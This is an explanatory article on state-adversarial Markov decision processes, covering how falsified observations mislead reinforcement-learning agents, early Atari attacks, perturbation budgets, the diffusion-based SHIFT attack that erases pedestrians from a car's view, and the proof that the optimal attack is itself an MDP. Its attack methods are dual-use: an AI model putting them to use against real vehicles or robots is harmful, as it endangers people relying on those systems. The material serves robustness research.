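# State-Adversarial Markov Decision Processes and the Optimal Observation Attack

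## What is an observation attack on a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and collects a reward. Training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. An observation attack slightly falsifies what the agent observes without changing the surroundings themselves, and the agent then acts on the false observation. The attacker may be a person, or may represent the worst error that a faulty sensor could produce.

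Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this situation as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The SA-MDP extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning.

### Markov decision processes and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

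Suppose a car is either in its lane or on the verge. Every second, the driving program either keeps the car where it is or moves it to the other position, and the manoeuvre always succeeds. The program earns a reward of 1 for each second that begins with the car in the lane, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, and it puts more weight on rewards that come soon. The discount can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the process stops at each step, so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about ten steps.

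Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value V_π(s) is the expected discounted return when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected discounted return when the agent starts in s, takes action a first, and then follows π. For example, a careful policy holds in the lane and crosses back from the verge. From the lane it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the verge it earns nothing for one second and is then in the lane, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action values follow from these two state values.

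| Position | Action | Next position | Reward | Q under the careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Hold | Lane | 1 | 10 |
| Lane | Cross | Verge | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| Verge | Hold | Verge | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Verge | Cross | Lane | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The arithmetic in the last column is the Bellman equation at work. In general form it reads:

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V_π(s′)]

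The value of a state is the average reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Each state has one such equation, and all of them are linear, so anyone who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can solve for the values, which is called policy evaluation. Suppose the driving program ignores its position and tosses a fair coin between holding and crossing. Then V(lane) = 1 + 0.45 × [V(lane) + V(verge)], and V(verge) is the same expression without the 1. Adding the two equations gives V(lane) + V(verge) = 10, so V(lane) = 5.5 and V(verge) = 4.5.

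Policy optimisation is a different task. Evaluation takes the behaviour as given and asks what it is worth; optimisation searches over behaviours for the best one. The equation changes in one place, where a maximum over actions replaces the average:

V*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)]

The careful policy passes this test. In the lane, holding is worth 10 and crossing 9.1, while on the verge, crossing is worth 9 and holding 8.1, so no change of action would improve the policy. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

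### A car with a false GPS reading

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is wrong, a policy that doesn't account for the error may steer the car into a wall. The error changes only the policy's input, not the car's true position, but the policy then chooses an action suited to the false position, and that action can cause a crash.

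The two-position road shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the lane and the verge are close enough together for an attacker to pass one off as the other. When the car is in its lane, the receiver reports the verge, and the careful policy crosses. Once the car is on the verge, the receiver reports the lane, and the policy stays there for as long as the false report continues. The return from the lane drops from 10 to 1 and the return from the verge from 9 to 0, although the transitions and rewards haven't changed. The coin-tossing policy does worse than the careful one without an attack, but the attack doesn't affect its returns of 5.5 from the lane and 4.5 from the verge because it never uses the reading.

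Observation attacks differ from other ways of interfering with an agent. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers attacks on the state, observation, action and reward. Shoving the car sideways attacks the state, and overriding the steering attacks the action. Older work on robust MDPs considers worst-case transition probabilities, for example when the car is heavier than the designer assumed, but the agent observes the true state. An observation attack leaves the laws of motion intact. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, altering the pixels that reach an agent in a video game does not move the object in the simulator.

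Since all the harm passes through the choice of action, it helps to have a measure of how far a false reading shifts that choice. The usual one is the total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and P′ over the same actions, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, P′) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − P′(a)|

Suppose a policy holds with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1 when the receiver reports the lane, but holds with 0.6 and crosses with 0.4 when it reports the verge. The two probabilities each differ by 0.3, and the distance is half the sum of these differences, which is 0.3. This is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Two drivers who followed these distributions and matched their choices as often as possible would still act differently 30% of the time. The distance ranges from 0, for identical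 distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. Some authors don't halve the sum, so their distance ranges up to 2 and the constants in their theorems change accordingly. The distance between the action distributions at the two readings is 1 for the careful policy and 0 for the coin-tossing policy.

### Why an attacker is not just a noisy sensor

Reinforcement learning already has a model for agents that cannot observe the state directly, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent instead receives an observation o, which occurs with a fixed probability p(o|s) in state s. Suppose the car's receiver reports the wrong position one time in ten, at random. If both positions were equally likely beforehand, a reading of "lane" makes it 90 per cent likely that the car is in the lane. If the car holds its position and a second, independent reading agrees,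 the probability rises to almost 99 per cent. The agent does best to keep such a probability distribution over states, called its belief state, and update it at each step. Acting well in a POMDP therefore usually requires memory, whereas an MDP requires none. Computing the belief state and the best policy exactly is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable".

Zhang and colleagues distinguish an attacked sensor from a very bad one. They argue that the observation probabilities of a POMDP cannot express a worst case, because an attacker has no fixed error rate. On the two-position road, for example, a POMDP can model a receiver that always swaps the two positions. A designer who knows about this fault can correct for it by reversing the rule, so that the car crosses on "lane" and holds on "verge". But an attacker would respond to the reversed rule by reporting the true position, and the car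 would leave its lane again.

However, once the attacker's rule is fixed and no longer responds to the agent, the agent does face a POMDP, as Russo and Proutiere (2019) observed in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*. That POMDP does not model the attacker's choice of rule.

### History: the attacks of 2017 to 2019

The first attacks on trained agents were adapted from image classification, where researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took agents trained on four Atari games and altered every frame with the fast gradient sign method. This method shifts each pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever way pushes the network away from its preferred action. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 in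 many cases cut the score by half or more, and the altered frames were indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8-bit images. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found such perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than random noise on the game of Pong. They also found that perturbing about 120 frames per game, chosen because the agent's own value estimate was high, did far more harm than perturbing about 125 evenly spaced frames.

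All of these perturbations were computed from the current frame, without considering which sequence would be worst. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) criticised this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and proposed choosing all the perturbations of an episode together to minimise the expected return. That problem grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so they used a heuristic in which the attacker waits until the agent strongly prefers one action to another, then pushes it towards its least preferred action. On five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame, with a quarter as many attacks. Their second method planned ahead using a model that predicted future frames, but it aimed to lure the agent to a chosen state rather than minimise the return.

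Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) came closer in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*. They trained a network to perturb the input of a fixed Pong agent so as to earn a long-term reward chosen by the attacker. In their case, the reward was for hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's line. In July 2019, a year before the SA-MDP was named, Russo and Proutiere formulated the search for the most damaging attack as its own MDP. They described the earlier gradient attacks as at best a first-order approximation of an optimal attack.

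### What the early attacks left open

That approximation leaves out the effect of later false readings, as the table of action values shows. An attacker using the table would calculate that one false reading in the lane lowers the careful policy's return from 10 to 9.1, a loss of 0.9. But the figure of 9.1 assumes that every later reading is true. If the false readings continue, the loss is 9, ten times as large.

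On this road, a short-sighted attacker would still choose the most damaging false readings but would underestimate the damage. In some other environments, it would choose the wrong readings. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid in which the agent's best route, to a reward of +1, and its worst route, to a penalty of −1, pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction. An attack that pushes the agent off its preferred action at every step will also do so in that square, which makes the agent less likely to reach the penalty. The most damaging attack leaves the agent alone in that square and misleads it elsewhere.

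Agents that don't use neural networks are also vulnerable. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy for a gridworld, using a table instead of a network so that there was no approximation error. An attacker who could misreport the agent's square as one of its four neighbours still repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. A better image-processing network would not have helped, because the policy was already receiving a perfect description of the wrong square.

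The first remaining question is how low the worst sequence of false observations can drive a trained agent's return, given a limit on how far an attacker may move each observation. The second is what in the agent or its surroundings keeps the loss of return small. The two drivers give a first hint about the second question. The driver whose action distribution shifts by the full distance of 1 between readings loses 9 from either position, while the driver whose distribution does not shift loses nothing.

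## What is a state-adversarial Markov decision process?

On the two-position road, the attacker could do damage only because it was allowed to pass off either position as the other. A state-adversarial Markov decision process specifies which substitutions are allowed. Zhang and colleagues define it as a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where S, A, R, p and γ are the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. The new component, B, gives each state s a perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation the adversary may show when the true state is s. The adversary is a rule ν that picks one member of this set, ν(s), for each state. The agent under attack, called the victim, receives ν(s) in place of s.

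Without the sets the problem can become trivial, because an adversary who may show any state can leave the victim with no information. The shape of the sets also matters. Suppose the receiver can report the verge when the car is in the lane, but not the lane when the car is on the verge, so that B(lane) = {lane, verge} and B(verge) = {verge}. The adversary can still make the careful policy leave the lane, but one second later a true reading brings the car back. The car therefore alternates between the two positions, and its return starting from the lane is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26, compared with 10 without an attack and 1 when the adversary may use both false readings.

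### One time step

Each step of an SA-MDP runs in a fixed order:

1. The world is in the true state s, and the adversary sees it.
2. The adversary picks ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the victim.
3. The victim draws an action a from π(·|ν(s)), its action distribution for that observation.
4. The world moves to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the victim earns R(s, a, s′). Both depend on the true state s.

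The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's. If the car is in the lane but the receiver reports that it is on the verge, the program picks an action suited to the verge but still gets a reward of 1 for that second, because the car was in the lane.

A program that kept track of that reward could tell that the observation was false. The victim in the basic model can't, because its policy takes only the current observation as input. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) studies victims with memory, and it hides the reward from them so that they can't use it to detect false observations.

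### Who knows what

The adversary sees the true state and optimises its rule against a policy π that it already knows. The victim sees neither the true state nor the adversary's rule. The designer commits to π before the adversary chooses its rule, which is why a designer who reversed the car's rule to correct for swapped readings gained nothing.

Security researchers call this a white-box attack, and it remains a common setting. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to teams of agents. In that paper, the adversary has access to the global state and the victims' algorithms, but can falsify only the local observations of the agents it has compromised.

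Few real sensors fail in the way that harms the victim most, but assuming a worst-case adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's expected return. If a sensor's errors follow a fixed rule that stays within B, the victim's expected return cannot fall below its return under the worst such rule. The bound does not cover errors outside the sets defined by B, which can do more harm.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary is stationary, deterministic and Markovian. A stationary adversary doesn't change its rule over time, a deterministic one always shows the same observation in the same state, and a Markovian one bases its choice on the current state alone. They point out that many existing attacks fit this description. These attacks compute the perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed parameters, so the same input always produces the same perturbation. An attack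 that alters every tenth frame doesn't fit, because it depends on the time step as well as the state.

Determinism is the least restrictive of the three conditions. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary draw the observation at random from B(s), but randomness gives it no advantage over the best deterministic rule when the victim's policy is fixed.

### Two rules, one policy

Once both π and ν are fixed, the value of a state satisfies a Bellman equation almost identical to the one for an ordinary MDP:

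V_π∘ν(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V_π∘ν(s′)]

The only change is that ν(s) replaces s inside the policy. The transition probabilities and rewards still refer to s.

The adversary turns the true state into an observation, and the victim turns the observation into an action distribution. Together, the two steps assign an action distribution to each true state, so they form a policy of the original MDP. Zhang and colleagues write this perturbed policy as π∘ν. All the standard results for evaluating a policy apply to it.

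Under one policy, the car holds with probability 0.9 when the receiver reports the lane and 0.6 when it reports the verge. If the adversary swaps the readings, the car holds with probability 0.6 in the lane and 0.9 on the verge. The two equations are V(lane) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.6 V(lane) + 0.4 V(verge)] and V(verge) = 0.9 × [0.1 V(lane) + 0.9 V(verge)].

| True position | Perturbed policy | Value with true readings | Value with swapped readings |
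|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Hold 0.6, cross 0.4 | 8.36 | 3.45 |
| Verge | Hold 0.9, cross 0.1 | 6.55 | 1.64 |

Someone watching only the car's movements could not tell whether the program was decent but receiving false readings, or poor and receiving true ones.

The merger also shows that in each state s, the adversary can only make the victim act as it would after some observation in B(s). The coin-tossing policy therefore loses no reward, because its action distribution is the same for every observation.

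For a given policy π, the optimal adversary ν* is the rule within B that minimizes V_π∘ν(s) at every state s simultaneously. Such a rule exists whenever the MDP is finite. The victim's return under ν* is its worst-case value.

### How the model differs from its neighbours

Several older models also describe an agent that faces uncertainty or an opponent. They differ in what the opponent may change and in what the agent sees.

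| Model | What the opponent may change | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | The observation, within B(s) | The observation ν(s) that the adversary chose |
| POMDP | Nothing, as there is no opponent | An observation drawn with fixed probability p(o\|s) |
| Robust MDP | The transition probabilities, within a given set | The true state |
| Two-player Markov game | The next state, through the opponent's own actions | The true state |
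| Action perturbation | The action that reaches the world | The true state |

The POMDP is the closest model to the SA-MDP, but its observation probabilities are fixed in advance, as Kaplowitz and colleagues also stress. Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the SA-MDP as a kind of "robust" POMDP, in which one policy has to withstand a set of observation processes. They warn against confusing it with the models already called robust POMDPs, where the worst case concerns the transitions.

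In a robust MDP, the agent always knows where it is. Suppose crossing can fail up to 20% of the time. The careful policy's worst-case return from the verge drops only from 9 to about 8.78, because the agent sees that it is still on the verge and tries again. The return from the lane stays at 10.

In a two-player Markov game, the opponent takes actions of its own. It might push the car onto the verge, but the program would observe this and steer back. Zhang and colleagues find that when the opponent's behaviour is fixed, the agent in a Markov game faces an ordinary MDP, whereas the victim of a fixed observation attack faces a POMDP.

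Action perturbation differs from an observation attack, although the car ends up doing the wrong thing in both cases. False readings have no effect on the coin-tossing policy, but an attacker who can override the steering can force the car onto the verge and hold it there. This reduces the policy's return when starting in the lane from 5.5 to 1.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove, however, that any SA-MDP can be rewritten as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only its own actions and observations. In the standard version of that game, both players move simultaneously, so the proof splits each time step in two. In the first half, the adversary picks an observation while the victim has only a dummy move. In the second half, the victim acts while the adversary has only a dummy move. Each half-step is discounted by √γ, so a full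 step is still discounted by γ. Rewards arrive in the second half-step, and dividing them by √γ makes the total return match the original exactly.

### Choosing the perturbation set

The definition allows any set of states as B(s). In experiments, it is nearly always a ball around the true state. Zhang and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm, under which the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single coordinate:

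B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝ_i − s_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i}

The radius ε is the perturbation budget. For simulated robots, the coordinates are heights, angles and velocities. These have different units, so the researchers first normalise them so that one ε can apply to all of them. For video games, the coordinates are pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The two papers by Zhang and colleagues use the following budgets.

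| Task | Budget ε |
|---|---|
| Atari games | 1/255 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 |
| Hopper, Humanoid | 0.075 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 |
| Ant | 0.2 (2020), 0.15 (2021) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 |
| Reacher | 1.5 |

The Atari budget, 1/255, is one brightness level of an 8-bit image, the smallest possible change to such an image. The robot budgets aren't based on a natural unit like this. They differ by a factor of 30 between Walker2d and Reacher, and the budget for Ant changed from one paper to the next.

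Some researchers use the ℓ2 norm instead, which measures straight-line distance, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) allows either. The choice matters more as the number of coordinates grows. Humanoid has 376 coordinates, and an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.075 can shift all of them by 0.075 at once. The false observation is then a straight-line distance of 0.075 × √376 ≈ 1.45 from the true one, about 19 times ε. An ℓ2 adversary with the same ε could move the observation a straight-line distance of at most 0.075.

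Both balls treat every coordinate and every state alike. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested how well this suits Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 coordinates, by adding a constant error to one coordinate at a time. Without errors, the trained agent's average reward over 20 episodes was 3,548. With an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, the average was 3,584, but the same error in the torso's angular velocity reduced it to 415. An error of 0.1 reduced the reward by at most about 7.5% on any coordinate, so the contrast appears only with larger errors. A constant error is also much weaker than one chosen by an adversary.

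### Sets fitted to the policy

Chen and colleagues respond by fixing a tolerable loss β and looking for the largest perturbation set that keeps the loss of discounted return within β. The usual procedure instead fixes ε and measures the resulting loss. In their set, each coordinate i has its own radius r_i(s), which varies from state to state. They call this set a performance-degradation non-uniform uncertainty set, or PD-NUUS.

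The exact problem is intractable, because an attacked agent visits different states from an unattacked one, and nobody knows which until the attack is specified. So they estimate the loss on the states that the unattacked agent visits, and add a penalty, with weight α, for perturbations that shift the action distribution a long way. Approximating the effect of a small perturbation by its slope and curvature then gives a formula for the radius:

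r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s)

The slope g_i(s) measures how quickly the quality of the chosen actions changes as coordinate i of the observation moves. M_i(s) is a cautious estimate of the curvature, which includes the penalty. The constant κ is the same for all states and grows with β. A coordinate gets a small radius wherever a small error in it would quickly lead to worse actions.

They compared the two kinds of set on three simulated robots, with four training methods and four attacks. On HalfCheetah, the agent trained with PPO, a standard method, had a discounted return of 421.5. With an ℓ∞ ball of ε = 0.2, the strongest of the four attacks reduced that return by 399.2. With the same ball, an agent trained with SA-PPO, a method designed for robustness, lost only 11.6. The same ε therefore leads to very different losses for different agents. With PD-NUUS and β = 40, the PPO agent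 lost 34.2 and the SA-PPO agent lost 22.4, both within the tolerance.

Control was looser elsewhere. Across all 48 combinations of robot, training method and β, the largest observed loss stayed within β in 77% of cases and within 1.25 times β in 85%. The worst misses were large, with one Walker2d agent losing 128.3 when β was 40. The true worst-case losses may be higher than these figures, since four attacks give only a lower limit. The method also still needs hand-tuning, because Chen and colleagues set α separately for each robot and training method, at values from 0.0075 to 0.25.

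An agent can also stay within the tolerance and still lose much of its reward over a whole episode. On Hopper with β = 40, the SA-PPO agent's discounted loss was at most 30.8, within the limit, but its undiscounted reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198 under one of the attacks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, so a robot that falls over late in the episode loses little discounted return. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using average reward instead.

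PD-NUUS fits the SA-MDP definition because it still assigns a set to each state. But it derives that set from the policy, so the set shows which errors the policy can tolerate. An engineer who wants to know the loss caused by a sensor that can be wrong by two degrees has to derive B from the sensor instead. A fragile policy will have a small set, so a small loss within it is not evidence of robustness.

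### Perturbations outside the ball

With images, a ball can exclude realistic false observations while including pictures that no camera would take. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a view from a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Perturbing every pixel by up to 15/255 covers the picture in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they are. Removing the pedestrians would matter to a driver and leaves a natural-looking picture, but that picture lies outside the ball because the pixels where they stood have changed too much.

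Their attack, SHIFT, produces such pictures with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They train it on unattacked play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During an attack, they adjust each generation step so that the victim's response to the finished picture has a low action value in the true state. A second network, trained to reproduce ordinary frames, helps keep the picture realistic.

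The attack comes in two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, and might remove the pedestrians from an otherwise accurate view. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the victim has already seen, and might show the car safely past a crossing it has not yet reached.

Sun and colleagues tested both on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, where an undefended agent scores 34.1 when not attacked. The victim in the table had a strong defence that uses its own diffusion model to clean up each frame before a cautious policy acts on it. PGD and PA-AD are attacks confined to an ℓ∞ ball.

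| Attack | Score | Steps with a changed action | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 |
| PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 |
| Rotating the picture by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

Rotation changed more of the victim's actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered the score less, so the damage depends on which actions change as well as how many. In the driving simulator, SHIFT-I cut the score of an undefended agent from 40.3 to 6.2. SHIFT-O was less effective when it could attack only a quarter of the steps, lowering an undefended agent's score in the shooting game Doom from 75.4 to 55.0.

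The realism column needs some caution, because the network that measures the error also guides SHIFT towards realistic pictures. On an independent measure of similarity to the true frame, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O scores 0.999 and SHIFT-I scores 0.990, while PGD at the larger budget scores 0.746. This supports the claim that SHIFT's pictures are hard to spot. However, PGD with a budget of 1/255 scores 0.997, so SHIFT's advantage over small perturbations is that it does more damage.

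The SA-MDP can accommodate pictures like these, since B(s) need not be a ball. The use of history is harder, because a Markovian adversary can use only the current state. For SHIFT-O, a modeller could solve this by including the last four true frames and actions in the state. That isn't enough for SHIFT-I, whose next frame also depends on the false frames it has already shown.

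## Why is finding the optimal attack on a fixed victim itself an MDP?

Zhang and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 of their 2020 paper that the adversary's problem is an MDP. For any fixed policy π, they construct an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the optimal adversary ν*. Solving this MDP finds ν* without trying every rule ν within B to see which leaves the victim with the lowest return. The two-position road has only four rules, but a grid of 100 squares where the adversary can report the true square or any of its four neighbours has up to 5¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10⁷⁰.

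The order of events within a time step explains why this works. Once the adversary has shown ŝ in state s, fixed probabilities govern both the victim's action and the next state. To the adversary, the victim is one more source of chance, like a slippery road. The probability of each next state depends only on s and ŝ, which is exactly what an MDP requires of a state and an action. (A victim with memory breaks this pattern, because its action also depends on what it saw earlier.)

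### Observations as actions

The adversary's MDP keeps the states and the discount factor of the original. Its actions are the observations ŝ that the adversary can show. Its transition probabilities average the original ones over the victim's possible actions:

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

Take the driving program that holds with probability 0.9 when the receiver reports the lane and with probability 0.6 when it reports the verge. The adversary earns the negative of the program's reward, so its MDP looks like this:

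| True position | Observation shown | Probability of lane next | Probability of verge next | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Lane | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Lane | Verge | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Verge | Lane | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Verge | Verge | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The table no longer lists holding and crossing because the averaging already accounts for them. The adversary's reward in each position does not depend on which observation it shows, so the adversary can do harm only by making the verge more likely.

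With the readings swapped, this program's return was 3.45 from the lane and 1.64 from the verge. To check whether another rule is worse for the program, suppose the adversary shows the true reading once and swaps the readings from then on. The return from the lane is then 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3.45 + 0.1 × 1.64) ≈ 3.94, above 3.45. From the verge, it is 0.9 × (0.4 × 3.45 + 0.6 × 1.64) ≈ 2.13, above 1.64. Neither change helps the adversary. In an MDP, a rule is optimal if no single change in any state improves it, so always swapping the readings is optimal.

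### An attack that first raises the victim's reward

In the road example, the adversary can't affect the reward of the current step, but in other problems it can. The observation that most reduces the victim's immediate reward may then not be the one that most reduces its long-run reward.

Suppose that in state X, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the victim in X, while action b gives a reward of 2 and leads to state Y. The victim can never leave Y, where every action gives a reward of −1. The victim plays a when it sees X and b when it sees a third state, X′. The adversary may show X or X′ when the true state is X, so B(X) = {X, X′}, but it must report Y truthfully. A run that starts in X never reaches X′, so X′ matters only because of how the victim acts when shown it. The discount factor is again 0.9.

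Without an attack, the victim earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. An adversary that minimises the immediate reward shows X at every step, because the victim then earns 1 instead of 2. It therefore never falsifies an observation, and the victim still gets 10.

The optimal adversary shows the victim X′. The victim plays b and earns 2, more than it would have earned at that step without the attack, but then loses 1 at every later step. The return from Y is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the return from X is 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.

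The discount factor determines which observation is worse for the victim. Showing X at every step gives the victim a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), and showing X′ gives it 2 − γ/(1 − γ). These are equal at γ = 1/3. Below that, the penalties in Y are discounted so heavily that the adversary does best by showing the true state, X.

### Why the reward is a ratio

In this example, the observation determines the victim's action and therefore its reward. In general, the victim chooses its action at random, and its reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the action it draws. The reward in the adversary's MDP can depend only on the state s, the observation ŝ and the next state s′, so it has to be an average over the actions that could have led from s to s′.

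The right weights for this average are the probabilities of each action given that the world did move to s′. Bayes' rule gives them as π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a) divided by the sum of the same product over all actions. For an observation in B(s), the adversary's reward is therefore

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)]

Suppose the victim picks one of two actions with equal probability. The first reaches s′ with probability 0.9 and gives a reward of 1, and the second reaches s′ with probability 0.1 and gives a reward of 5. Nine out of ten arrivals in s′ follow the first action, so the victim's average reward on reaching s′ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, lower than the unweighted average of 3. The adversary's reward for that transition is −1.4.

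The denominator is the transition probability p̂(s′|s, ŝ), here 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The Bellman equation multiplies the reward by this probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves −(0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) = −0.7. If the denominator is zero, s′ cannot follow s when the victim observes ŝ, so the reward can be set to any finite number.

The ratio is unnecessary if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Russo and Proutiere use a reward r(s, a), so the adversary's reward is −Σ_a π(a|ŝ) r(s, a). Both versions give the same expected return. Both also replace a random reward with its mean, which is harmless here because the adversary minimises the victim's expected return. An adversary that cared about the spread of the victim's returns would need the full distribution.

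### A penalty for forbidden observations

Lemma 1 uses a definition of an MDP in which every state offers the same actions. The adversary in state s could therefore choose an observation outside B(s). Zhang and colleagues prevent this by giving the adversary a large negative constant reward C whenever it shows a forbidden observation. C has to be low enough that no later gain can make up for it.

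Let M_min and M_max be the smallest and largest values of the victim's reward R. An adversary that always stays within B earns at least −M_max per step, so its return is at least −M_max/(1 − γ). An adversary that shows a forbidden observation earns C now and at most −M_min in each later step, so its return is at most C − γM_min/(1 − γ). The forbidden observation is always the worse choice if

C − γM_min/(1 − γ) < −M_max/(1 − γ)

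This rearranges to

C < −M_max − γ(M_max − M_min)/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the lowest one-step reward a permitted observation can bring. The second is the most the adversary could gain over all later steps by changing which state comes next. Zhang and colleagues also require C to be below −M_max, but the inequality already implies this.

In the example with X and Y, the rewards range from −1 to 2. The rewards in X′ must also lie in this range, because the bound covers all states. C must therefore be below −2 − 9 × 3 = −29.

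A weaker penalty can fail. Suppose B(X) contains only X, so that showing X′ is forbidden, and suppose C is −10. An adversary that obeys the rule receives −1 at every step, for a return of −10. If it breaks the rule once, it receives −10 and then 1 at every step in Y, for a higher return of −10 + 9 = −1. In this case any C below −19 is enough to prevent the violation, while −29 is enough for every MDP with the same discount factor and range of rewards.

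Russo and Proutiere define a list of permitted observations for each state, so they don't need a penalty. The optimal adversary is the same with or without the penalty.

### The same value with the opposite sign

Let ν be any deterministic rule that stays within B, and let V̂_ν(s) be its expected discounted return in the adversary's MDP. The proof that V̂_ν is the negative of the victim's value starts from the ordinary Bellman equation for ν:

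V̂_ν(s) = Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s, ν(s)) [R̂(s, ν(s), s′) + γ V̂_ν(s′)]

Substituting the definitions of p̂ and R̂ cancels the denominator of the ratio, which leaves

V̂_ν(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [−R(s, a, s′) + γ V̂_ν(s′)]

Multiplying both sides by −1 gives

−V̂_ν(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ (−V̂_ν(s′))]

Both −V̂_ν and the victim's value V_π∘ν satisfy this equation. For γ < 1 the equation has only one solution, so −V̂_ν = V_π∘ν in every state. In the example, the optimal adversary's return is 7 from X and 10 from Y, so the victim's is −7 from X and −10 from Y.

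An optimal adversary exists by the standard theory of MDPs. A finite MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, and the penalty keeps this policy within B. The policy maximises V̂ in every state, so it minimises the victim's value in every state. An attacker can therefore choose it without knowing the starting state.

Random observations don't help the adversary, for the same reason. If it chooses randomly among several observations in a state, the victim's expected return there is a weighted average of the returns each would give. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it, so the adversary does at least as well by always showing the observation with the lowest return.

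### Why repeated sweeps find the worst case

The worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. The equation for the best policy takes a maximum over actions, whereas this one takes a minimum over permitted observations. Zhang and colleagues write the right-hand side as an operator 𝓛, which turns any table of values V, with one number per state, into a new table:

(𝓛V)(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

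The worst-case value is the table that 𝓛 leaves unchanged. Repeatedly applying 𝓛 to any starting table converges to it, because 𝓛 is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times what it was.

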